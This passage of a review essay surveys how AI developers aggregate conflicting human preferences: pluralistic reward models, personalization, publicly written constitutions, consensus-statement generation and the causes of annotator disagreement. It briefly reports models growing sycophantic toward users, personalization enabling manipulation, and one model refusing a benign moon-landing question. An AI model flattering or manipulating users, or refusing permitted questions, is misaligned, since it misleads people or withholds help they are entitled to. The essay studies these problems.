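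A small number of reward models can represent a large population for the same reason that a small opinion poll can. If each of k reward models copies the preferences of a randomly drawn annotator, the expected squared error on a pair of responses is p(1 − p)/k, where p is the share of annotators who prefer the first response. This is at most 1/(4k), so 25 reward models can bring the average squared error down to 0.01 however large the population is. Because developers cannot observe anyone's complete preferences in practice, Halpern and colleagues train the reward models one at a time, fitting each new one to the gap between the annotators' actual split and the existing set's prediction.

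They tested this on four datasets with several judgments per pair. Sets of two to four reward models often had lower error than any single ranking could achieve, and the gains tapered off after about six. However, a single ranking is a weak baseline because it treats every preference as unanimous. If the scores from ordinary Bradley-Terry training are treated as probabilities, their error in the 55/45 example is only 0.03. A stronger argument for the set is that a developer can use each reward model to train a separate policy with a coherent point of view. The developer can then show users the answers from all the policies, let them select one, or draw one at random according to the weights.

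Halpern and colleagues also keep the set small to avoid echo chambers, since people who choose among four models will share theirs with many others. They prove that a developer can remove reward models with extreme views and still represent the population fairly well. The guarantee is weak where disagreement is common. To ensure that the removed models have at most a tenth of the total weight, the developer can count a model as extreme only if it conflicts with annotators more than 11 times as often as the best reward model does. In the dataset with the most agreement, even a reward model that sided with every majority would conflict with 16% of judgments, so no model could conflict 11 times as often.

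### What can go wrong for the user

A system can help minorities without harming majorities only if it knows which group each user belongs to. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on pairs of responses that are equally good in general but differ in how well they suit a particular user. The best model chose correctly less than 76% of the time. Suppose 70% of users want direct answers and 30% want cautious ones, and a system identifies each user's preference with 76% accuracy. Compared with a model that is always direct, the minority's chance of a suitable answer rises from zero to 76%, but the majority's falls from 100% to 76%. The average rises from 70% to 76%, but this is not a Pareto improvement because the majority is worse off. With a 90-to-10 split, the average also falls, from 90% to 76%. A system can limit this harm by keeping the default until it has strong evidence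 of a user's preference, or by asking the user, as Gârbacea recommends.

Real conversations are harder to learn from than simulated ones. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had models infer lasting facts about users from their past conversations. The models often inferred too much, such as that a user was learning French because of a single translation request, or that a user had five years of marketing experience because of a fictional cover letter. Models also judged 40% to 60% of the inferred facts relevant to a new prompt, while human annotators judged about 20% relevant. Even when the models received only facts that the annotators had approved, the annotators rated 54.6% of the personalized responses no better than generic ones. The annotators were judging on other people's behalf, so the users themselves might have disagreed, but the result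 suggests that personalizing a response doesn't necessarily improve it.

Flattery is a different kind of failure, because the user may like it. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from each of 38 people. They had five models respond to personal dilemmas, with and without this history, and measured how often a response found no fault with the person asking. A stored summary of the user raised this rate by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1. Unrelated synthetic conversations also made Llama and Gemini more agreeable, so personal information is not always the cause. Learning from each user's choices could make flattery harder to prevent, because other annotators can outvote someone who rewards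 praise in pooled data but have no effect on that person's own weights.

Personalization may also reinforce political views. Jain and colleagues found that models' political explanations moved toward a user's opinions when the models could infer those opinions correctly. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model on simulated feedback, one from an audience of 90% Democrats and the other from an audience of 90% Republicans. On new survey questions that divide the parties, the copies gave different answers 12% to 41% of the time, depending on the model family. In a single run with a smaller model, the difference fell from 31.9% to 3.8% when both copies were trained on aggregated feedback from the whole population instead.

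A single model shared by everyone still carries the risk if it adapts to what it knows about the user. When Törnberg and colleagues trained a version of Mistral on feedback labeled by party, the model gave self-described Democrats and Republicans different answers to 19% to 24% of questions. A version of Qwen did so for only 3% to 4%. Because these experiments use deliberately lopsided or labeled feedback, they show that the mechanism works but don't measure how strong it is in commercial chatbots.

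Gârbacea proposes giving users control and requiring systems to expose people to diverse views. Control alone may not do much. In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026), 102 people used a news recommender, half of them with extra controls, and both groups steered it toward less politically diverse news. A diversity requirement could work better, but it overrides what some users ask for. Gârbacea replies that many people would rather not live in a filter bubble, and that a system can learn this preference too. Pooled training has the opposite fault. Gârbacea cites a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question.

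The most serious worry is manipulation, because a profile that helps a chatbot give useful advice also reveals which arguments and emotional appeals will work on that person. The company behind the chatbot could use the profile to sell products or change votes, or could gradually shift what users want and then present the result as the users' own preference. Poole and Jahanbakhsh think no change to the method can remove this risk, because the ability to persuade comes with the ability to personalize. They suggest telling users when a response is tailored to their values. Neither they nor Gârbacea measured how much more persuasive such responses are. Gârbacea answers that a model built for the majority also influences people, by making them more alike. That is a fair point, but a uniform model cannot exploit one person's particular weaknesses in the same way.

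### Who sets the shared limits

Bounded personalization needs limits that apply to everyone, and people disagree about where to set them. Suppose a user on an extreme diet wants encouragement. Some people will see this as a private choice about tone, while others will see a safety risk that no preference should override. Both groups can accept Gârbacea's principle that only behavior with mainly internal effects should vary, and still disagree about whether this case qualifies. Factual accuracy raises the same problem whenever people dispute the facts.

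For the intermediate options, someone similarly has to decide which answers are reasonable, which viewpoints are permitted, which population to match, or when an unusual reward model is too extreme to keep. Even PReF has a collective part, because all users share its base rewards. If none of the base rewards measures something a user cares about, the user cannot express it through personal weights.

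The same limits apply to all users, so setting them is a collective decision. If three groups rank strict, moderate and loose limits as Condorcet's voters ranked their options, majority voting cycles again. Duncan Black's result rules out such cycles when opinions follow a single scale from strict to loose. That may be plausible for a single topic such as diet advice, but less so for a package covering medicine, politics and sex.

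Companies currently decide how their models should behave. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, object that this lets a few powerful institutions determine what counts as harmful or helpful, and therefore which views their models spread or suppress. Gârbacea proposes open deliberation and procedures that people can challenge, as in a legal system, but does not specify a rule for resolving disagreements that remain after deliberation.

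## The view that people should agree on principles or statements instead

People who disagree about individual answers may still agree on rules for giving them. Someone who wants blunt medical advice and someone who wants gentle advice might both agree that a chatbot should never hide that a symptom is dangerous. Several proposals therefore ask people to choose collectively among written principles, or among statements that express a group's opinion, instead of among responses.

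### Standards that the people affected could accept

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want an AI system to follow norms suited to its social role, and they sketch such norms for a general-purpose assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. When options such as two careers are hard to compare, it helps the person understand them and leaves the choice open. It may put someone's lasting values ahead of a momentary request, and it refuses to harm others on a user's behalf. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer these norms only as a starting point because they think society should settle them collectively.

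Some of the people affected by a norm would have more say over it than others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto over a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted short stories, even if most users would enjoy it. They appeal to the contractualist idea that a standard must be one that nobody could reasonably reject. This veto requires a reason that others ought to recognize, whereas in the model of Habib and colleagues a group can rule out an answer merely by finding it unacceptable. It therefore depends on which objections are reasonable, and people who disagree about abortion or blasphemy also disagree about that.

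Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply in several ways to the worry that people won't agree. Each party can run its own system if that system hardly affects outsiders. Even selfish parties have an interest in minimal safety standards for systems that do affect others. Designers could also use the norms that people would accept if they bargained, without anyone actually having to bargain. This last reply is the weakest, because somebody has to predict what people would accept, and those people get no chance to refuse.

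Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle*, reach a similar position by asking what would justify an AI system's conduct to the people it affects. They argue that neither human intentions nor the formula "helpful, honest and harmless" gives enough guidance when several parties are involved. For example, if a user wants help reviewing a restaurant they never visited, the user's claim to assistance conflicts with the owner's claim not to be harmed by lies. They want systems to follow principles that come from a fair process for handling such claims. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, had already argued that the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than the true morality.

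Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the main benefits of agreement are practical, such as cooperation between self-interested parties. Gabriel and Keeling emphasize the process itself, so they would probably find even a sensible set of principles inadequate if a company wrote it alone. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) argues that the rules should be set through fair public deliberation.

Deliberation still has to produce a text, and people may still disagree when it ends. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) propose aligning powerful systems with the considered judgments of all humanity in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*. They concede that this requires an aggregation function but take no position on which one is right.

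### Collective Constitutional AI

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) trained what they believe was the first language model to follow principles written by members of the public. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had never come across generative AI, because a pilot without this filter produced poor data.

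Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 example statements, including "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Participants normally had to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on at least 30 statements before adding one. Together they wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that this kind of training could not fulfill, which left 275.

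Polis also sorts people into groups that vote alike, and here it found two. Huang and colleagues scored each statement s by its group-aware consensus, which multiplies the estimated shares of the two groups that agree:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) · P(agree | group 2, s)

If 90% of one group and 85% of the other agree with a statement, its score is 0.77. If 99% and 50% agree, the score is 0.50, even if the first group is ten times as large as the second. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution, which put the cutoff at 0.723. Neither share can exceed one, so every statement above the cutoff had the support of at least 72% of each group. The score also depends on how many groups the software divides people into. A statement with 90% support in every group scores 0.81 with two groups but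 0.66 with four, which is below the cutoff.

The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction for comparing responses. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Anthropic has said that the model that judges responses in Constitutional AI uses one randomly drawn principle at a time (quoted in Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, 2025).

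Preferences therefore still have to be aggregated after the vote on principles. If a developer fits Bradley-Terry scores to the model's choices, the principles take the annotators' place, and the result is roughly a Borda count with one ballot for each principle. An idea that appears in two principles gets two ballots. Huang and colleagues merged duplicates to avoid this extra weight, whereas the word "harmless" appears six times in Anthropic's own constitution. Huang and colleagues also gave every principle the same weight, although people probably care about some more than others, and left the model to handle conflicts between principles.

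To test the effect of the public's principles, they trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities. The models did about equally well on general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the other) and grade-school math (85.6% and 85.2%). Human raters found them about equally helpful but slightly favored the Anthropic model on harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to a 53% win rate. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

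These results show that a public process can produce principles that a developer can use without making the model less capable. They are weaker evidence that the model does what the public wanted, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether it followed its constitution. The participants also voted without seeing examples of how a model might behave under each principle.

### A slate of statements for a divided population

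Statements that split the two groups could not enter the public constitution. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to keep such views by selecting a slate of statements, each representing an equal share of the population. A language model can write statements that no participant proposed.

The method relies on two kinds of query. A discriminative query asks how much person i agrees with statement α, written uᵢ(α), and a language model predicts the answer from what that person has said in a survey. A generative query asks for a new statement that suits a group of a given size within a set of people. For n people and a slate of k statements, each statement represents n/k people. The procedure repeats two steps until the slate is full:

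1. Among the people whom no statement represents yet, find a group of n/k people and a statement α for which the lowest agreement in the group is as high as possible.
2. Add α to the slate and set that group aside.

Suppose 100 people need a slate of ten statements about a chatbot's jokes. If 70 accept only permissive statements and 30 accept only strict ones, the slate will contain seven permissive statements and three strict ones.

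Fish and colleagues prove that the procedure provides what they call balanced justified representation. This means that if at least n/k people would all agree with some statement at level θ or higher, at least one of them is represented by a statement they agree with at level θ or higher. They prove this by considering the first round in which the procedure sets aside a member of such a group. Until then the whole group was available, so the procedure could have chosen n/k of its members together with the statement they share. The procedure chooses the people and statement with the highest minimum agreement, so the member it set aside must also agree with their assigned statement at level θ or higher.

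The promise to one member applies to every subset of the group with at least n/k members, so fewer than n/k members can end up below θ. In the example, at least 21 of the 30 people who want strict rules are guaranteed a statement they agree with at level θ or higher, the level that one shared statement could have given all 30.

The proof assumes that the language model answers both kinds of query perfectly. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) allows for mistakes, and for a limit on the statements' total length or a similar quantity. If predictions of agreement can be wrong by up to β and new statements can fall short of the best by up to δ, the guaranteed level drops by 2β + δ. A group must also be 1/(γμ) times as large to be sure of representation, where γ and μ are one for a perfect generator and lower for a worse one. For example, on a seven-point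 scale with β = 0.5, δ = 1 and γμ = 0.8, a group must be 25% larger, and its guaranteed level is two points below θ. The guarantee depends on how accurately the developer estimates these errors.

Lazar and Manuali (2024) report in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* that 84% of participants in a pilot on abortion policy said the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". That is encouraging if the aim is to describe opinion. But the slate of statements doesn't determine whether a chatbot asked about abortion should present every statement, draw one at random, or use the one that suits the user.

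### One statement for the whole group

A group that has to act together needs a single text. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model at DeepMind to write one. Their 3,211 British participants, in 746 small groups, wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. The model read a group's opinions and drafted 16 consensus statements. A reward model then predicted how much each member would agree with each draft, given that member's own opinion. Unlike an ordinary reward model, it kept people's scores separate until an explicit rule combined them:

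W = (average of uᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

Here uᵢ is member i's predicted agreement, and α sets how much the rule favors the least satisfied member. When α is 1, the rule uses the geometric mean. Suppose one draft scores 6, 6 and 3 with three members and another scores 5, 5 and 4. With α = 0, W is the average, so the first draft wins by 5 to 4.67. As α grows, W approaches the lowest score, so the second draft wins by a margin approaching 4 to 3.

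Participants preferred the resulting statements more than 70% of the time over those from models that had only been prompted, and more than 65% of the time over the best opinion written by a person. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to disagree with the statement, so the text depended on what people had written. Changing α did not reliably affect the average or lowest agreement. Perhaps the choice of rule matters less when a model can write a compromise than when people must choose from a fixed list. One null result in small groups can't establish that, but it is the most interesting evidence here for changing what people vote on.

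The Habermas Machine, which a Google DeepMind team presented in 2024, chooses statements by voting instead of adding up scores. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues describe the procedure in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*. The model drafts 16 statements, predicts how each member of the group would rank them, and keeps the winner under the Schulze voting rule. It does this four times. The members then rank the four winners themselves, and the same rule picks one. They write critiques of that statement, the model drafts revised versions, and the group votes again.

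The Schulze rule compares chains of majority victories, each as strong as its narrowest margin. Among the 23 voters in the earlier example, A beats B by one vote, B beats C by three, and C beats A by seven. The chain from B through C to A has a strength of three, and A's direct victory over B has a strength of one, so B ranks above A. B's direct victory over C has a strength of three, and the chain from C through A to B has a strength of one, so B also ranks above C and wins.

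Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and opinions within groups moved closer together. On average, minority members' views had some influence on the winning statements. Chooi and colleagues object that average influence doesn't protect any particular minority, since the Schulze rule always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one, however narrow its majorities.

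They propose choosing from the proportional veto core, an idea that Hervé Moulin published in 1981. A coalition that makes up a share t of the group can block a statement if all its members prefer more than a share 1 − t of the possible statements to it. If the model writes A, B and C equally often in the earlier 55/45 example, the 45% minority prefers two thirds of the statements to A, which it ranks last. This exceeds the 55% threshold, so the minority can block A. The whole group can block C because everyone prefers B to C. Only B is left, whereas the Schulze rule would choose A.

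This result depends on how often the model writes each statement. If it writes A 60% of the time and the others 20% each, the minority prefers only 40% of the statements to A and can't block it. The majority prefers 60% of the statements to B, more than the 45% it needs to block B, so A wins even though no one's preferences have changed. Chooi and colleagues accept this dependence because it allows a small minority to block an insult that makes up only 1% of the drafts. They add that voters must find the model's mix of statements broadly acceptable, so the group has one more thing to agree on before it starts.

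They also examine whether a few drafts are enough. If a coalition needs an extra tenth of the possible statements to block one, at least a tenth of all statements cannot be blocked. Sixteen independent drafts then have at least a 1 − 0.9^16, or 81%, chance of including such a statement. Identifying it can take many more samples. In tests with simulated voters, the Schulze rule sometimes chose statements that large coalitions would block, while statements that a language model wrote to find common ground usually did well.

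Lazar and Manuali object to the role of language models in such procedures. They argue that a fair and transparent procedure is necessary where people disagree deeply and have unequal power, and that some parts of democracy are valuable in themselves, so a model should not automate them. They would keep models out of formal democratic decisions and use them to improve informal public debate. Their objection is strongest where a model predicts people's votes, as in the generative method and the first stage of the Habermas Machine. It is weaker against the second stage, where the members rank the statements themselves.

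### Who writes the principles in 2026

Developers have adopted written principles much more readily than public procedures for writing them. In 2026 company staff still write the main documents, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Public input is occasional and advisory. After the Collective Constitutional AI experiment, Anthropic added a principle on disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about a thousand people, compared their views with the Model Spec and changed some passages. In both cases the company chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers.

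### From agreed words to particular cases

Even a real vote on principles might not settle how a chatbot should act in a particular case. Suppose everyone accepts that a chatbot should be respectful, but 60% think this allows it to correct a user's grammar unasked and 40% think it doesn't. They would vote unanimously for the principle and still disagree about the case. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to carry it out, so some of the consensus they measured could come from the principles' general wording.

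Edelman and colleagues say that no one could consistently apply the principle "The AI should be fun", a statement from the public process. In another of their examples, a student asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam. An instruction to be helpful could justify giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the concepts without solving the problems.

Consensus statements can blur disagreement in the same way. In an example from Bakker and colleagues, one participant wanted lower speed limits, another wanted them only in places such as built-up areas, and a third was mostly content with the current limits. The model's statement described the current limits as appropriate and called for stricter enforcement and more education about the effects of speeding, including pollution. It touched on everyone's concerns but included neither proposal to lower limits.

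Edelman and colleagues favor asking people what they would attend to in a hard case. In their method, moral graph elicitation, a chatbot interviews participants about cases such as a Christian girl who wants advice because she is considering an abortion. It looks for considerations that should guide the answer, such as kindness or support, and filters out slogans for or against abortion. These considerations are probably more useful to a developer than a list of slogans. But two people who both want a compassionate answer may still disagree about what compassion requires.

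Buyl and colleagues measured how often a list of principles fails to determine which of two responses is better. As principles, they used the 21 example statements from the Collective Constitutional AI project, and they took pairs of responses from two public datasets of human choices. For each pair, GPT-4o judged which response, if either, each principle favored. The principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of the pairs. On the rest, either all the principles that favored a response agreed, or no principle favored either one. Adding principles leaves fewer pairs without guidance but tends to create more conflicts, so a developer can't easily remove both problems.

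Even when the principles favored the same response, human annotators chose the other one 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's dataset and 14.4% of the time in the second dataset. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh. Nobody had asked the annotators to follow these 21 principles, and GPT-4o may have misjudged some of the pairs. The figures are better evidence that people also consider things such a list leaves out.

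Buyl and colleagues used conflicts between principles to work out which ones each annotator prioritizes. They counted each conflict as a win for the principle that agreed with the annotator's choice, then fitted scores to the principles with the same logistic formula that RLHF applies to responses. In Anthropic's harmlessness dataset, people gave high priority to rejecting cruelty and conspiracy theories, and low priority to obedience and free speech. The researchers also scored the principles for AI models and counted how many pairs each model ranked in the opposite order from the people.

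| Model | Pairs of principles in the opposite order |
|---|---|
| Reward models trained on the people's choices | 14% and 21% |
| Small language models trained with those reward models | 44% and 71% |
| GPT-4o | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% |

Two companies could therefore adopt the same principles and still get chatbots that behave differently. The figures for the small language models are less reliable. One of them contradicted the agreed verdict of the principles about two thirds of the time, so it may have been bad at comparing responses. All the language models also judged responses they had not written themselves. Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that such audits can miss failures, because a model's interpretation of a principle shows in what it writes for users, which may differ from the responses in a fixed dataset.

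Resolving a conflict between principles is a form of aggregation, with principles in place of voters. Majority rule can produce a cycle from three principles' rankings of three answers, just as it can from three people's rankings, and Arrow's theorem applies to any rule that uses only the principles' rankings. Arrow's ban on dictators is less compelling here because, although it is unfair for one person to decide everything, it can be sensible to give one principle, such as preventing serious injury, priority over all the others. But the slightest difference in the risk of serious injury would then outweigh any difference in usefulness. A developer who wants to avoid that has to weigh the principles against each other, and people who accept all of them may disagree about the weights.

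Courts also apply general principles to cases that nobody foresaw, and Buyl and colleagues compare annotators and models to judges. Legal precedents develop case by case, which leaves time for review and correction, but a model's interpretation of a principle can spread to millions of conversations at once. Buyl and colleagues want developers to document how their systems resolve conflicts and to let people review the results. Huang and colleagues suggest having the public judge particular cases as well as principles. This would expose disagreements that general wording conceals, but the developer would again have to combine people's conflicting judgments of individual responses.

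## Dispute one: what annotators' disagreement means and what comparisons reveal

The views described so far differ partly because their supporters explain disagreement differently. A developer who discards minority labels assumes that the minority made mistakes. Supporters of personalization attribute disagreement mostly to taste. Critics who deny that text is a social state add that annotators may read the same words differently. People who want votes on responses or principles expect moral conflicts that clarification won't remove. A 60-to-40 split in the labels fits all four explanations, so choosing among them requires other evidence.

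### How often annotators disagree, and about what

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets for which they had each annotator's judgment. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Annotators preferred different responses on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because HelpSteer2 annotators scored each response separately and the researchers inferred preferences from the scores.

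The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes. The table leaves out two kinds of disagreement over refusals, neither of which exceeded 5%.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
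| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute more than 75% of the disagreements to factors such as length, complexity and ambiguous prompts, and conclude that most disagreement comes from personal preference rather than error. They may be too confident, because they inferred the causes from the texts without asking the annotators, and agreed only moderately with each other about those causes (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two careless annotators can also disagree about a pair that happens to differ in length. The finding about reward models is firmer. Ordinary reward models favored one response about as decisively when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even if the training data included every annotator's label.

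The mix of causes depends on the prompts. These datasets consist mainly of everyday requests, whereas *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) deliberately includes controversial topics. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Some conversations were about personal values, some were about topics that divide the participant's community, and some could be about anything. Participants rated up to four opening responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100, with no guidelines on what makes a response good.

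The resulting ranking of models depended on who took part and what they discussed. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, and Mistral 7B rose seven places among participants in Africa. In the representative American sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being someone's favorite when shown with three others.

*Whose Gold?* (2026) points out that no two PRISM participants rated the same response, so these results don't measure how often people disagree about one. Some of the differences between countries may come from the topics people chose. *Whose Gold?* also shows how a summary can hide disagreement. MultiPref's crowdworkers and expert annotators often disagreed about individual pairs, yet both groups' judgments ranked six language models in the same order. With ten models, the same amount of disagreement would have a 0.86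 probability of changing the order.

### Errors and lasting differences

The obvious way to check for error is to ask the same person twice. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out what this check can establish. Suppose three populations each split evenly between responses A and B.

| Population | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with themselves | "Neither", if allowed |
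|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a view but wavers at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always choose A, half always choose B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody prefers either, but the interface forces a choice | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Ordinary data contain only the even split, so a developer can't use them to decide whether to average out noise, personalize, or ask a better question. Repeating questions identifies the population with two fixed camps, and adding a "neither" button identifies the one with no preference.

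For mixed cases, let m be a person's chance of choosing A minus their chance of choosing B. Two people with values m and m′ disagree with probability (1 − m · m′)/2. Averaging this over pairs of different people, and over pairs of answers from the same person, gives

D(different people) − D(same person) = τ/2

where each D is a rate of disagreement and τ is the variance of m across people, which measures lasting disagreement. Suppose half of annotators choose A 80% of the time and the other half choose it 20% of the time. Two different people disagree 50% of the time, and one person asked twice disagrees with themselves 32% of the time. The gap of 18 points is half of τ, which is 0.36. A developer could average this gap over a whole dataset, so each pair would need only a few labels.

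The formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent apart from the person's general leaning. Someone who remembers the first answer and repeats it will look more decided than they are. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data.

The few studies that asked people to repeat a comparison suggest a good deal of wavering. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose the same side again in 68.0% of 75 comparisons: 73.9% when their original preference was strong and 58.6% when it was slight. Someone who chose one side 80% of the time and the other 20% would also repeat a choice 68% of the time. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 PRISM participants returned after two years to rate and rank four models. Within the same sitting, they gave their highest rating to the model they ranked first in only 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% by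 chance. Yet 92% still endorsed what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave. People's general views may be steadier than their particular choices, although it is easy to agree with one's own broadly worded statement.

PRISM-X also offers indirect evidence on taste. If lasting personal differences explained most disagreement, a model trained on each person's own ratings should clearly beat one trained on everyone's. In a blind test of opening responses, participants chose the individually trained model 31.8% of the time, the pooled one 28.5%, and an untuned one 22.0%. The small advantage over the pooled model could mean that people mostly want the same things, or that about 46 ratings per person are too few to learn from.

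Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should establish whether labels express preferences before deciding how to combine them. Decades of survey research show that people answer questions on which they have no opinion and often construct a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from a set of harm ratings, the majority verdict changed on 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Inconsistent answers therefore do not simply cancel out. But the filter also changes whose ratings count, and someone who sees both sides of a hard question may have good reason to answer inconsistently.

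*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports that annotators who went back and forth between two responses disagreed with others more often, while those who reread the text agreed more often. Some apparent disagreement between annotators may therefore come from individual annotators being undecided.

### The developer's standard or the annotator's own view

Some disagreement depends on what the developer asked for. A 2023 paper by Kirk and colleagues sorts datasets by how precisely they define their terms. Kirk and colleagues call a task prescriptive if it provides detailed definitions and descriptive if it leaves the terms to the annotator, names they take from work by Röttger and co-authors on labeling subjective text such as hate speech. PRISM was descriptive, while OpenAI's WebGPT project was prescriptive. WebGPT's contractors received a video and detailed instructions meant to make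 comparisons as unambiguous as possible.

Whether the task is prescriptive or descriptive changes what a majority vote means. Suppose each annotator has a 70% chance of picking response A. If the task is prescriptive, A is the correct answer and the errors are independent, then the majority of three annotators is correct 78% of the time. Voting improves accuracy, and a few well-trained people may do better than a representative sample. If the task is descriptive and 30% of people prefer B, the same vote hides their view more often than a single annotator's label would. The choice of annotators then matters a great deal, because different people would give a different result that is no less correct.

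Prescriptive labeling moves the conflict over values to the writing of the guidelines, where the developer usually decides alone. It also doesn't guarantee agreement. A Baidu team precisely defined qualities such as safety and took the majority label from three annotators, but agreement remained low. Some developers mix the two approaches without saying so. Kirk and colleagues quote an early OpenAI paper that calls evaluating summaries subjective and, on the same page, discusses averaging labels to reduce "noise". Unless a developer says whether annotators should give their own opinions or apply its guidelines, no one can tell whether a dissenting label is a mistake.

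### Separating readings from values

Repeating a question cannot reveal that two people understood it differently. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each will still answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues regard this as a fault in the question that personalization would wrongly treat as a difference in values.

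MultiPref provides partial evidence, because its annotators compared each pair of responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness as well as overall. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) looked at pairs in which one response was better on at least one of these qualities and worse on none. Annotators' overall choices contradicted their own judgments of the three qualities in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. Their choices contradicted the average judgments of the other three annotators in 28.8% of comparisons. Substituting a single other annotator's judgments made a similar difference.

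In these cases, people disagreed about which response was more helpful, truthful or harmless rather than about how much each quality should count. But the rule applies only where no quality has to be traded for another, so the result doesn't measure how often different weights cause disagreement elsewhere. Annotators may also have adjusted their detailed judgments to fit a verdict they had already reached. Their judgments of helpfulness can also depend on how they read the text, what they believe is true or what they value.

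A better experiment would measure readings and values separately. Take the earlier reply that advises an upset user to do whatever makes them feel better. Researchers could write out its possible meanings, such as "talk to a friend" and "do anything that brings relief, even if it hurts someone". In separate sessions, annotators would say which meaning they saw in the reply, rank the meanings without seeing the reply, and choose between the reply and a rival response. With m(i, y) again standing for what annotator i takes response y to mean, let vᵢ be the value i places on each meaning. The researchers would predict i's choices from vᵢ(m(i, y)) and then swap in one part at a time from another annotator, j:

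- vᵢ(m(j, y)) keeps i's values but uses j's reading.
- vⱼ(m(i, y)) keeps i's reading but uses j's values.

The main source of disagreement is whichever one, the reading or the values, makes the predictions worse when borrowed. Researchers could also show a random half of annotators the user's situation and a sentence stating what the reply recommends. If 40% of pairs of annotators disagreed without this help and 15% with it, ambiguity or missing context would account for 25 percentage points. Researchers could repeat questions to find out how much of the remaining 15% is error, and ask separately about the relevant facts to detect false beliefs. The method is limited because annotators may also read the written-out meanings differently.

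Results like these would favor different views.

| Finding | View that it would support |
|---|---|
| People contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other | Disagreement is mostly error or indifference, and pooled scores lose little |
| Lasting disagreement mostly concerns length, format and tone | Models should adapt to each user within shared limits |
| Disagreement falls sharply once annotators know the context and the intended meaning | Treating responses as fixed alternatives is a mistake, and better questions should come before better voting rules |
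| People still disagree about right and wrong after clarification | Developers need an explicit voting rule or agreed principles |
| The remaining majority preferences often form cycles | A single ranking is arbitrary, and a lottery has more appeal |

For everyday requests, the evidence so far favors adapting the style of responses, although error is a substantial second cause of annotators' disagreement. There is much less evidence for moral questions, because PRISM, the dataset with the most suitable conversations, lacks repeated judgments of the same response.

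### What win rates leave out

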